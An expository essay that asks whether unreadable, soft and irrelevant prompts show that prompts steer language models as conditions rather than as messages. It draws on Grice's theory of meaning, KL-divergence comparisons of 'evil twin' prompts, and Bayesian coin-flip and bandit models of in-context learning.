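# Optimized, soft and nonsensical prompts as evidence that prompts work as conditions rather than messages

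## How a language model uses a prompt

A prompt is the input that a person or program gives a language model. Most prompts are ordinary sentences, such as "Describe the star formation process." In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) gave that sentence to Vicuna-7B, a small chat model, and then searched for a different prompt that would produce similar answers. They found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect". Nobody could recover the instruction from that string, though the words "of stars" reveal the topic. By the paper's measure, the string's answers are closer to the original prompt's answers than those produced by "What leads to the creation of new stars?", but not as close as those produced by "What is the star formation process?".

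Researchers have collected many such prompts since about 2020. Some are unreadable strings, some are lists of numbers that don't correspond to any text, and some are readable sentences that have nothing to do with the task. Together they raise the question Melamed and colleagues ask at the start of their paper, whether a prompt has to make sense to a human reader to work. Judging the answers requires some knowledge of what a model computes from a prompt.

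### Tokens and embeddings

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, units from a fixed list that forms the model's vocabulary. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) compares three ways of doing this. Using single characters keeps the vocabulary small, but "My grandma makes the best apple pie." becomes a sequence of 36 tokens. Cutting the same sentence into whole words gives only seven, but this method needs a very large vocabulary and cannot handle new words. Current practice is to use word pieces such as "ing", "pre" and "cious". Common words like "is" often get their own token, and single characters stay in the vocabulary so that the tokenizer can spell out anything else.

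The Llama tokenizer, which Melamed and colleagues used in their work on Vicuna, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, while that of the later Llama 3 has 128,000 (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). Any sequence of tokens is a valid input, whether or not it forms a sentence. With 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁵ different ten-token prompts, and people would only ever write a tiny fraction of them. The string about stars consists of word pieces, one of them in Cyrillic letters, in an order that no writer would choose.

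The model then replaces each token with an embedding, the vector (a list of numbers) that represents that token at the model's input. *Distribution Prompting* (Wang, Zhu and Shi, 2025) describes this step as a look-up table with one entry per token. In the largest model used in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021), each vector contains 4,096 numbers. Many models also add a vector for the token's position, because without some information about order they could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

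Training sets the entries in the embedding table, and they stay fixed afterward. The rest of the model operates only on vectors, so it accepts any vector of the right length, and soft prompts depend on its accepting vectors that match no entry in the table.

### From the prompt to a distribution over outputs

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks whose main component is an operation called attention. At each position, the model computes a vector called a query, along with a key and a value for every token up to that point. It multiplies the query with each key to get a score for that token. It then rescales the scores so that they add up to one, uses them as weights to average the values, and passes the average to the next step. It does this many times in parallel and in many layers. Through attention, a token near the start of a prompt can affect an output hundreds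 of tokens later.

At the end of the last layer the model produces one score z for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

q(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_w)

Here v is the token in question, and the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. The result is the next-token distribution, which gives every token a probability above zero, though for most tokens it is tiny. To produce text, a program picks a token from this distribution (either the most probable one or a random draw), adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

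The probability of a whole output follows by multiplication. Write p for the prompt and d for an output with m tokens, d₁ to dₘ. Then

P(d | p) = P(d₁ | p) × P(d₂ | p, d₁) × … × P(dₘ | p, d₁, …, dₘ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". Suppose the prompt is "Where is the capital of the US?" and the model gives "Washington" a probability of 0.8 as the first token, a comma 0.5 after that, and "DC" 0.9 after the comma. The output "Washington, DC" then has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36, leaving aside the special token that ends the answer. Long outputs get very small probabilities. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, comes to less than one in a billion. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

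The prompt p appears in every factor of the formula, so changing it can shift the probability of every token in the answer. The formula also holds for any p, so an unreadable string fixes a probability for each possible output just as a sentence does. Experiments are needed to determine whether the resulting distribution is useful.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute these probabilities, come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the parameters start out random, and a training program adjusts them to raise the probability of the token that comes next in each text. Zeng and colleagues write the quantity to minimize as the negative log probability of the training texts, averaged over the texts. Llama 3 was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and it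 continues text. Given "Describe the star formation process.", a base model might explain how stars form, but it might just as easily add a second exam question, since such sentences often appear in lists of exam questions.

An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to answer requests. Zeng and colleagues describe two steps in this training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with good answers, usually from human experts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people mark which of two answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Both steps change the model's parameters but not the formula for P(d | p). Still, a result on one kind of model need not carry over to the other, because the instruction-tuned model has been trained extensively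 to treat its input as a request.

Vicuna is instruction-tuned, and models of this kind normally receive a prompt inside a template, a fixed frame of text that marks where the user's turn begins and ends. Melamed and colleagues kept the template in place while they searched for their strings but left it out of the examples they print. In the example about stars, the unreadable string therefore appeared where a user's request usually goes, and some of its effect may be due to that position.

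### Measuring how far apart two prompts are

To claim that two prompts do the same thing, one needs a measure of the difference between the distributions they produce. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outputs x it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over all outputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

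A case with two possible outputs shows how it behaves. Say that a readable prompt makes the model answer "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, and that an unreadable prompt gives 0.5 to each. With natural logarithms the divergence is

0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

A better unreadable prompt, which gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, lowers the KL divergence to 0.037. The order of the two distributions matters because the first supplies the weights. Swapping them in the first comparison gives 0.511 instead of 0.368, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

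Melamed and colleagues estimate the divergence because nobody can sum over all the answers a chat model might give to a question about stars. They have the model generate answers to the original prompt, compute the log probability of each answer under both prompts, and average the differences. The estimated divergence is 4.4 for the unreadable string, 16.3 for "What leads to the creation of new stars?" and 0.7 for "What is the star formation process?"

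These figures apply to whole answers. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual in this field, 4.4 means that a typical answer to the original prompt is about 80 times less probable after the unreadable string. If the answer is 200 tokens long, each token is on average about 2 per cent less probable, compared with about 8 per cent for the prompt that scored 16.3.

The comparison also makes the unreadable string look slightly better than it should. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, came up with "What leads to the creation of new stars?" when it was shown the generated answers and asked to guess prompts that could have produced them, so the question is not a careful rewording of the original. KL divergence is also sensitive to the wording and layout of an answer as well as its content, so two prompts with the same meaning can still have a high divergence if their answers tend to open differently. The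 plainer question's score of 0.7 shows that ordinary English can come much closer to the original than the string did.

### Gradients, and why tokens resist them

An optimized prompt comes from a procedure that improves a numerical score, such as the KL divergence from a readable prompt or the share of correct answers on a set of questions. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole field as a search among all possible prompts for the one with the best average score, while the model stays unchanged.

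The main tool is the gradient. When a score depends on many numbers, the gradient lists, for each of them, how much the score would change if that number rose slightly. Taken together, these slopes give the direction in which the score rises fastest, and the opposite direction is the one in which it falls fastest. Training works by taking many small steps of this kind. Phuong and Hutter write one step as

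θ ← θ − η × ∇loss(θ)

where θ stands for the parameters, ∇loss(θ) for the gradient of the quantity to minimize, and η for a small step size. Optimizing a prompt can use the same arithmetic on a different target. The parameters stay frozen, and the gradient describes how the score would change with the vectors at the model's input.

If those vectors can take any value, this works because each small step leads to another valid vector. Tokens don't allow small steps. Their ID numbers are only labels, so tokens 5,112 and 5,113 may have nothing in common, and there is no token halfway between "star" and "sun". One can still compute a gradient at a token's embedding, but a small step along it leads to a vector that isn't in the embedding table.

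A search over tokens can use the slope of the loss to choose which token to jump to, but this can lead to a bad choice. Suppose each embedding is a single number and there are three tokens: A at 1, B at 0 and C at −1. Let the loss at a point x be (x − 0.4)², where lower is better. At A, the loss is 0.36 and the slope is 1.2, so the loss falls as x decreases. A free vector can move gradually to 0.4, where the loss is zero, but a search restricted to tokens has to jump to B or C. If the slope stayed constant, a jump to B would lower the loss by 1.2 and a jump to C would lower it by 2.4, so C looks better. In fact, the loss is 1.96 at C, far worse than at A, and 0.16 at B, the lowest of the three tokens. The slope at A is accurate only for small moves, and both jumps are too long.

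The same problem is much harder to see with thousands of dimensions and tens of thousands of tokens. Methods that search over tokens therefore use the gradient as a rough guide to promising replacements. Wang and colleagues, for instance, go through the prompt from left to right, choose the token that looks best at each position by this kind of straight-line estimate, and repeat until the score stops improving.

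Optimized prompts come in two kinds. A hard prompt consists of tokens from the model's vocabulary, readable or not, and anyone can type it into another model. A soft prompt is a sequence of trained vectors placed before the input, and these vectors need not match any token. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) describe them as "outside the token alphabet" in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*.

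## Messages and conditions, and the argument from meaningless prompts

A soft prompt contains no words, so it cannot steer a model through the meaning of words. A good answer to "Describe the star formation process." does not prove that the model takes in the request and acts on it, though that is the obvious explanation. Testing this explanation requires a definition of a message that yields predictions.

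Here, an input counts as a message if it has its effect because the receiver works out what it means. A paraphrase of a message should then have the same effect, since it means the same thing. For example, "Shut the window" works on a person in the room as well as "Close the window" does. A change in meaning should also change the effect, even if the wording hardly differs, as with "Open the window". If paraphrasing an input changes its effect, at least part of that effect comes from something other than its meaning.

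The test is easy to misapply, because what looks like a paraphrase may differ in content. As with the prompt about stars, GPT-4's guess at an original prompt can lie further from it than the unreadable string does. For "Name two ways to aerate soil." the guess "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" scored 19.4, against 3.7 for the string, which Melamed and colleagues call the prompt's "evil twin". The guess leaves out the number two and adds a garden, so one would expect it to have a different effect if prompts work as messages.

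### Grice on meaning

In *Meaning*, the philosopher Grice (1957) separated two senses of the verb "mean". In the natural sense, spots on the skin mean measles, so if the patient does not have measles, the spots did not mean measles. In the non-natural sense, three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full. They still mean this if the conductor rings three times by mistake on a half-empty bus.

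Grice then asks what gives the rings their meaning. A learned association is not enough. People put on a tail coat before a dance, and anyone who sees them do it will conclude that they are going to one, but the coat doesn't have a meaning as the rings do. An intention to produce a belief is not enough either. Someone who leaves B's handkerchief at the scene of a murder wants the detective to suspect B, but the handkerchief doesn't mean that B is the murderer.

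On Grice's account, a person means something by an utterance when he intends it to produce an effect through the audience's recognition of that intention. Suppose a man shows Mr. X a photograph of Mr. Y behaving too familiarly with Mrs. X. The photograph would make Mr. X suspicious even if he found it by accident. If the man draws the scene instead, the drawing has its effect only if Mr. X takes it as an attempt to inform him and not as a doodle. Grice also requires that the recognition be "a reason and not merely a cause" of the effect. He therefore denies that a special grunt means anything when someone blushes whenever he hears it and recognizes that the grunter wants him to blush.

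Grice's account is too strict to apply to prompts unchanged. A search program that finds an unreadable string has no intention for anyone to recognize, so the string would be meaningless by definition, whatever experiments showed. Whether a language model can have reasons is a separate dispute. The definition of a message given above therefore drops the speaker's intention and the receiver's reasons. It keeps only the idea that the effect must come about by a certain route, which experiments can investigate.

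### A password, smoke, a code word and an accent

A guard opens the door to anyone who says "swordfish". The password is not a message, because "a large sea fish with a pointed bill" has the same content but doesn't work, and a nonsense password would have worked equally well. Changing the content is a weak test, by itself, of whether an input is a message. Replacing "swordfish" with "herring" changes the content and ruins the effect, as it would with a message, but so would any other change, because the password has to match exactly.

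An input that passes the paraphrase test may be a message, or it may only be evidence of something the receiver cares about. A smoke signal is a message. It has its meaning by agreement, for example that strangers are coming, and the lookout can send it when nobody is coming. It passes the test because drumbeats with the same agreed meaning would get the same response from the village. Smoke above a field is a natural sign of fire, and a lecture handout on Grice, *Meaning* (2022), lists it next to the measles. This smoke seems to pass the test too, because a red glow at night would also make the villagers run for their buckets. But the glow doesn't restate the smoke; it is a second piece of evidence for the same fire.

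What counts as a paraphrase depends on the receiver's code, and a person who lacks the code can mistake a message for nonsense. Merchants used to save money on telegrams with code books, in which one word stood for a whole sentence. Suppose "galosh" stands for "Ship the goods on Monday." The full sentence would work in its place, and so would any other word the book lists for that sentence. But if a clerk without the book replaces "galosh" with "overshoe", the goods won't be shipped, and he might wrongly conclude that "galosh" works like a password. Some researchers suspect that unreadable prompts are like this, and belong to a private language of the model.

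A final example is a caller who asks a bank for its opening hours. The clerk notices a Scottish accent and gives the hours of the Edinburgh branch. The accent changed the answer although the caller said nothing about Scotland, so it worked like Grice's tail coat, but the caller's question was still a message. Prompts have something like an accent in their spelling, register and layout, and *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that a model's performance can be highly sensitive to wording and formatting. Such sensitivity is evidence that form matters, but not that content is irrelevant, because the same prompt can work as both a condition and a message.

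### Every prompt is a condition

A condition is any input p on which the model's predicted distribution over outputs, P(d | p), depends. Practically every prompt meets this definition. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) starts from the same formal point. People also respond to conditions in this thin sense. Someone is more likely to pass the salt after hearing "Please pass the salt" than after silence, but the request is still a message.

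So prompts are conditions, but that claim is almost uninformative without the further claim that their effect does not depend on their content. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) accept the word "condition" but reject the further claim in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, where they describe prompts as "semantic conditions" on how a model interprets its input. In tasks such as claim checking and multi-step question answering, they found that prompts differ both in how strongly they push a model and in the direction of meaning in which they push it.

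The added claim that prompts do not work as messages has three versions. The weak version is that some prompts can steer a model without relevant content, which one clear example would prove. The middle version is that the content of ordinary prompts does not explain how they work. Strange prompts alone cannot establish this, however many researchers collect, because showing that content is unnecessary leaves open what it does when it is present. The strong version is that no prompt is a message, which a single prompt shown to work through its content would refute.

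None of these claims is about the user, who usually does mean something. *The meaning of prompts and the prompts of meaning*, a semiotic account from 2025, treats the prompt as a communicative act in which the user encodes an intention. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) classified 2,000 English prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, half from 2023 and half from 2025, and found that about 98 per cent were requests or questions. Among requests for a task, the share that named the action fell from 62.9 to 48.0 per cent between the two years. Part of that drop comes from follow-up turns such as "Try again", but the share also fell in opening prompts, from 67.6 to 55.4 per cent.

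Šekrst and Karlić conclude that users now rely on the system to work out what they leave unsaid. They acknowledge that the newer prompts may come from different people, and a user's confidence does not measure what happens inside the model. Their data do show a problem with the phrase "says nothing about the task". In the 2025 sample, 75 of the 984 requests and questions were raw material with no instruction, such as pasted code. Taken literally, the phrase also describes these prompts. A person who received one would still have a fair idea of what the sender wanted, so a prompt's content has to include what it implies.

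### Where the conditioning view comes from

*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) is an early statement of the view. OpenAI had shown that GPT-3 did better when the prompt contained a few solved examples. Reynolds and McDonell argue that the examples mostly help the model locate a task it learned in pretraining, since a few translated sentences, for example, are too little to teach anyone French. Many readers had instead taken OpenAI's result to mean that the model learned the task from the examples.

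Reynolds and McDonell's evidence is a French-to-English translation test, scored with BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one. On the larger of two models, a prompt in OpenAI's format with ten examples scored 27.9. A bare prompt with no examples, just the label "French", the phrase to translate and the label "English", scored 33.3. On the smaller model, the bare prompt scored slightly lower, 23.5 against 25.1. Adding one example to the bare prompt lowered its score by more than five points on both models. Reynolds and McDonell looked at the outputs and concluded that the model was treating the example as an earlier part of a continuous story.

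This result comes from one task, and OpenAI itself had reported 38.3 with 64 examples on a model that was probably the same size as the larger one. The result makes it plausible that examples do something other than teach the task. It is not evidence that a prompt's content doesn't matter, since the bare prompt names both languages and anyone who read it would know what to do.

Reynolds and McDonell's advice on writing prompts sounds more like a theory of conditions. They point out that GPT-3 predicts how any person could continue a text, not how one particular person would. If the prompt is "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence, the next line might well be more French, and in their experience this was the most common failure. A good prompt has to be inconsistent with continuations its writer doesn't want. But they also hold that predicting how a human text continues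 involves modelling its writer's intentions, and they recommend finding prompts by thinking about how people use language.

A related view, which circulated from 2022, treats the model as a simulator. On this view, a model trained to predict text is like the laws of physics, and the prompt is like the starting state of a system that evolves under those laws. The characters in the output may have beliefs and goals, but the model has none, so the prompt isn't addressed to anyone. Someone who types a question sets up a scene in which a person has just asked something, and the model produces what tends to come next, which is often an answer.

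The simulator picture suits base models better than instruction-tuned ones, whose further training pushes them towards answering. Even in a base model, a prompt's content can still matter under this picture, because most prompts set up a scene by describing it, and a different description sets up a different scene.

### Conditioning that runs through meaning

Andreas uses this to reply to the conditioning view. He argues that to predict a text well, a model may have to infer what the text's author believes, wants and intends to convey. He claims that current models sometimes form partial, approximate representations of these states, which then influence what the models write.

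In one of his examples, a small content test, he gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf being dropped in a vacuum chamber, and he varied one clause about Pat. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, Pat predicted in the completion that both would fall at the same rate. When it said Pat had never seen the demonstration before, Pat predicted that the bowling ball would land first, and the completion went on to explain why this was wrong.

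For a cleaner case, Andreas built a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten propositions that its author believes but doesn't state the author's type. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles to predict the next token. A linear classifier could identify the author's type 98 per cent of the time from the network's internal state at the fifth token of a new article. He then set the network's starting state to the average state for articles by the first type of author, and 89 per cent of the time it wrote propositions that such an author believes.

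That last step matters for soft prompts and unreadable strings because an averaged state is a list of numbers with no meaning in any language. It steered the network by putting it into the state that articles by that type of author normally produce. So an input with no content of its own can activate a representation that the model formed by reading meaningful text. If meaningless prompts generally work this way, they show that a model can be steered without reading a message, but not that it fails to read the messages in meaningful prompts.

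Andreas also discusses an experiment with TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which the most frequent answer on the internet is false. With a standard prompt, a model answered about 38 per cent of them truthfully. The figure rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully, and fell below 20 per cent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither prompt gave any information about the test questions. Andreas thinks each prompt specifies an author with a certain goal, whom the model then imitates.

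The reply has a gap, because inferring who wrote a text is not the same as recovering what the text says. In the toy encyclopedia, the network uses "cats are mammals" partly as a symptom of the kind of author who would write it, much as the bank clerk uses the accent. Bayesian prediction, which weighs the possible sources of a text against one another, needs only symptoms. Professor Smith is a better case for Andreas because the prompt describes him in words, though one would have to paraphrase the description to be sure that its content produces the effect. Andreas says that the experiments reveal only narrow slices of belief and intention. They still show that a prompt can be both a condition and a message, so anyone who denies that ordinary prompts are messages needs a further argument.

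### The argument

Meaningless prompts are supposed to be evidence that prompts work as conditions rather than messages. Some are optimized prompts, and others are irrelevant prompts, which are readable sentences unrelated to the task.

1. Some optimized or irrelevant prompts steer a model as well as readable, relevant ones.
2. These prompts say nothing about the task.
3. Ordinary prompts work in the same way.

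So ordinary prompts work as conditions, not messages.

The main objection to premise 1 is that unreadable twins only approximate the prompts they imitate and work unevenly on other models. Against premise 2, *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) reports that unreadable prompts often end in an intelligible token that leads into the output, and contain keywords loosely related to it. The objection to premise 3 is that two inputs can have the same effect in different ways, as when Grice's photograph and drawing each make Mr. X suspicious.

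Premises 1 and 2 imply only the weak claim that content is not necessary. Any conclusion about ordinary prompts depends on premise 3, where the phrase "in the same way" is ambiguous. If it means only that every prompt enters the formula P(d | p) in the same way, the premise is true, but the conclusion is just the empty statement that prompts are conditions. To imply more, the premise must be about what happens inside the model between prompt and output. Even then, it implies the strong claim that no prompt is a message only if it holds for every ordinary prompt.

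Premise 3 can also be used against the argument. If ordinary prompts work through their content, as most users assume, and unreadable prompts work in the same way, then unreadable prompts also work through content, and premise 2 is false. The similarity between the two kinds of prompt therefore supports the argument only if what they share is something other than content. The keywords that Rakotonirina and colleagues found are a reason to doubt this.

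## Why the best condition need not resemble the task

An unreadable prompt could carry information about a task through keywords. It could also do so without them if a language model treats its prompt as evidence about the source of the text. Evidence need not resemble what it is evidence for, as smoke doesn't look like fire, and in some simple cases one can calculate that the best prompt for a task looks wrong for it.

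### A prior over hidden tasks

The calculation relies on a theory about well-trained predictors. Texts have hidden features that shape every sentence without appearing in any one of them, such as the genre, the writer's opinions or the job the text is doing. Write τ for such a feature, and call it the task. A Bayesian predictor starts with a prior, a probability P(τ) for each task before any text has come in. After a prompt p, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

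P(τ | p) = P(p | τ) × P(τ) / P(p)

The factor P(p | τ) is the probability that a text from task τ would begin with p. The prediction for an output d is then an average over tasks, with the posterior as weights:

P(d | p) = Σ P(d | τ, p) × P(τ | p)

On this theory, a prompt steers the predictor by making some tasks more probable and others less.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave an early version of this theory for language models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They wanted to explain in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For example, after "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3's most probable next word is "Polish". On their account, the pretraining data includes many short biographies that go from name to nationality to occupation, and the examples raise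 the posterior probability that the prompt is this kind of text. This is a more precise version of Reynolds and McDonell's idea that examples locate a task already learned in pretraining.

The prompt is still an odd text, because a biography that has just reached "German" might continue with "physicist", but hardly ever with "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the predictor can still find the right task, given enough examples, if each example adds more evidence for that task than the odd joins between examples take away. They measure this evidence by summing, over the tokens of an example, the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of the right task and those of a wrong one. For every wrong task, the sum has to exceed an error term for the joins.

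The proof assumes that the predictor matches the pretraining distribution exactly, that the task occurs in pretraining, and that the texts come from hidden Markov models, simple generators in which a chain of unseen states produces the tokens. As *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, the theorem does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language. Xie and colleagues also generated a small artificial dataset with hidden Markov models. Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, both learned to pick up tasks from examples when trained on it, and this ability depended on the hidden tasks in the data.

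### Why training favours a Bayesian predictor

Genewein and colleagues give a more general argument that doesn't depend on hidden Markov models. Suppose that training repeatedly draws a task from the prior, draws a text from that task, and adjusts the network to make the text more probable. The network's average loss exceeds that of the ideal Bayesian predictor by exactly the KL divergence between the two, which is zero only when they make the same predictions. A network that is flexible enough and trained for long enough therefore learns to predict as Bayes' rule would. The agreement is in the predictions, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, notes that such a model does not explicitly apply Bayes' rule to a written-down prior.

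Real networks fall short of the ideal predictor. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits the error in learning from examples into the gap between the network and the ideal predictor, and the uncertainty about the task that remains even for the ideal predictor. This uncertainty shrinks as the prompt gets longer.

It is still unclear how large the gap is for large language models. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from toy problems to practical models. But *Learning Source Structure* (2026) points out that a low average loss does not prove that a model is Bayesian, and cites tests in which language models violated a condition that Bayesian predictors must meet. The condition applies when the order of the observations carries no information, as with coin flips. If a Bayesian predictor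 gives the first flip a 70 per cent chance of heads, its forecasts for the second flip, averaged over the possible results of the first, must also give heads a 70 per cent chance. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) proposes a method for bringing language models closer to meeting this condition.

### Two coins

The consequences are easiest to see where the ideal predictor is known exactly. *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2026) studies predictors of coin flips. In its main example, half of the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 20 per cent of the time, and half from a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The prompt is a short run of flips meant to make the predictor behave like the 70 per cent coin. Most people would try a prompt with about 70 per cent heads.

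With no prompt, the predictor gives heads a probability of 45 per cent, halfway between the two coins. After a prompt, the weight on the 70 per cent coin is

w = 1 / (1 + (0.2/0.7)^heads × (0.8/0.3)^tails)

and the predicted share of heads is 0.7 × w + 0.2 × (1 − w). For five heads, (0.2/0.7)⁵ is 0.0019, so w is 1/1.0019, or 0.998. The prediction is then 0.7 × 0.998 + 0.2 × 0.002, which comes to 69.9 per cent. Other prompts give the following values.

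| Prompt | Weight on the 70% coin | Predicted heads |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 45.0% |
| 5 heads | 0.998 | 69.9% |
| 4 heads | 0.993 | 69.7% |
| 4 heads, 1 tail | 0.983 | 69.1% |
| 3 heads, 2 tails | 0.858 | 62.9% |

The best prompt of any length is all heads. A head is 3.5 times as probable from the 70 per cent coin as from the 20 per cent coin, while a tail is about 2.7 times as probable from the 20 per cent coin, so each tail cancels most of the effect of a head. Ten flips with exactly seven heads give the 70 per cent coin a weight of 0.997, slightly less than five heads alone. Pretraining has already fixed how that coin behaves, so the prompt only has to identify it, and tails are evidence for the other coin.

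A prompt of all heads is a poor sample of the task. The target coin, which lands heads 70 per cent of the time, gives five heads in a row about one time in six and ten in a row less than 3 per cent of the time. Someone who saw only the prompt would guess that the goal was a coin that nearly always lands heads.

That guess would be right for a predictor with different pretraining. Suppose the training coins can have any bias, all equally probable. The predicted chance of heads is then (heads + 1) / (flips + 2), so five heads give 86 per cent. With at most ten flips in the prompt, the best choice for a 70 per cent forecast on the next flip is six heads and two tails, which gives exactly 7/10. If the predictor has to forecast ten flips instead of one, the best choice is seven heads and three tails, which does look like the task. But if the training coins lean towards tails, the best ten-flip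 prompt for the same forecast can have eight heads, because extra heads are needed to offset the lean. The goal is the same in all these cases, but choosing the best prompt requires knowing the pretraining distribution.

### Which tasks a prompt can reach

In the example with two coins, a prompt of all heads works because the target is one of the coins used in training. Genewein and colleagues generalize this. If the target is a single task with a probability above zero in pretraining, some sufficiently long sequence of ordinary tokens brings the ideal predictor arbitrarily close to optimal performance on that task, because it concentrates the posterior on the target. The length can matter in practice. When Genewein and colleagues trained small networks on coins of every bias and then targeted a 20 per cent coin, even the best prompt of six flips fell short of the optimum.

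In general, a prompt cannot make a predictor optimal for a mixture of tasks. Suppose again that the training coins can have any bias, and that the goal is to predict sequences that come from a 20 per cent coin half of the time and from an 80 per cent coin the other half. The posterior would need two peaks, but with this prior it can only have one, which gets narrower as the prompt gets longer. A prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would put the peak at 50 per cent, which matches neither coin. Wenliang and colleagues searched prompts of up to 100 flips for this mixture and found that using no prompt worked best. Genewein and colleagues found that trained vectors did not reach the optimum on this mixture either, though retraining the network's parameters did.

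A prompt also cannot, in general, reach a new task that requires behaviour unlike that of any task in pretraining. No prompt can get 90 per cent heads out of the predictor trained on the 20 and 70 per cent coins, since its forecast is always a weighted average of the two. A prompt can bring the forecast for one flip close to 60 per cent. If the prompt may have ten flips, the best one is five heads and five tails, which gives 59.8 per cent, even though a 60 per cent coin lands heads more often than tails. The match doesn't last, because as flips from the 60 per cent coin come in, the posterior drifts towards the 70 per cent coin.

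Both limits have exceptions. If pretraining used only two coins, with biases of one third and two thirds, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails keeps the predictor at an even mixture of the two. A predictor that covered every computable source could in principle approximate any computable target, including mixtures, but the prompts might have to be extremely long. For large language models, Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which tasks are new, because nobody has an explicit description of what pretraining covered.

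### An expert's example and a better one

People often prompt a model with demonstrations of the behaviour they want. Wenliang and colleagues tested this on the two-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, or arms, without knowing how often each pays out. They trained predictors on the records of artificial players whose skill ranged from random choice to expert play. Before each choice, the expert drew a random guess of each arm's payout rate from its current, uncertain estimate, then picked the arm with the higher guess. Each record had eight choices with their rewards, a separator, and then 300 choices by the same player on two new arms. The first eight choices therefore gave information about the player's skill but none about the new arms.

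An obvious prompt for expert play is eight choices by the expert. Wenliang and colleagues checked all 65,536 possible prompts of that length and found better ones. In the best, the player tries one arm, wins nothing, then switches to the other for the remaining seven choices and wins every time. (The last reward makes no difference.) The player looks lucky and hardly explores, but the game is so easy that skilled play is easy to tell from random play. Faced with these rewards, the expert would choose the second arm seven times running in about 42 per cent of games, whereas a random player would do so in only one game in 128.

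With the best prompt, the predictor won more on new arms than with an expert demonstration of the same length. Demonstrations had to be about four times as long to do equally well. The demonstrations also did worse than a handmade prompt that showed no exploration. Pretraining covered the target and the demonstrations came from the target, so neither of Genewein and colleagues' limits explains the difference.

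### Searching with limited data

In the coin example, the best prompt follows from a formula. A search program usually has to score prompts on a limited sample from the task, and an unrepresentative sample can lead it to choose the wrong prompt. The same two training coins can show this, with prompts of up to five flips and a forecast of one flip. If a sample of ten flips from the 70 per cent coin happens to contain six heads, the prompt with the best score is two heads and a tail, which produces a 61 per cent forecast of heads.

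Wenliang and colleagues derive the chance that the search picks the correct answer, five heads. It is about 65 per cent with a sample of ten flips, 55 per cent with 100 and 68 per cent with 10,000, so collecting more data can make the search less reliable. Four heads and five heads are almost equally good, and the search picks five only if at least 69.8 per cent of the sampled flips are heads. A wrong choice hardly affects performance here, but it matters to anyone who wants to interpret the result, since a second run may produce a prompt that suggests something different.

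Wenliang and colleagues ran a test on real language, using film reviews from IMDB. They trained GPT-2 and a small Gemma-3 base model further on the reviews. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote positive and negative prompts about films, ranging from a single adjective to about 20 words, and the researchers measured how probable each prompt made real positive and negative reviews. For Gemma-3, "An easy 10 out of 10." and "A+." were among the best prompts for positive reviews, and "Regrettable." and "Hooey." were among the best for negative ones. For GPT-2, "Already forgetting about it." was among the best for both.

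The winning prompts averaged about three words. Wenliang and colleagues suggest that longer prompts do worse because they mention details that don't fit most films, such as the quality of the animation. The search was unreliable here too. It seldom found one of the best prompts with 250 reviews, and it needed roughly 1,700 for a 50% chance of finding one. Published methods typically use about 200 examples.

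The GPT-2 result for positive reviews is as odd as anything in the coin experiments, but most of the other winning prompts make it fairly clear what kind of review will follow. The test could not have found an unreadable winner, because Gemini wrote every candidate as a readable remark. The test therefore gives little support to the idea that the best prompts for a language model look unrelated to the task.

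### Strange prompts as evidence

Five heads are rational evidence for the 70 per cent coin if the reader knows about the two training coins, but to anyone else they look like a wrong description of the goal. A prompt's strangeness is therefore a weak reason to accept the argument's second premise, that such prompts contain no information about the task. Five heads don't describe a 70 per cent coin, but they are relevant to it. The coin predictor is still a clear case of steering without a message, though in a toy world without language.

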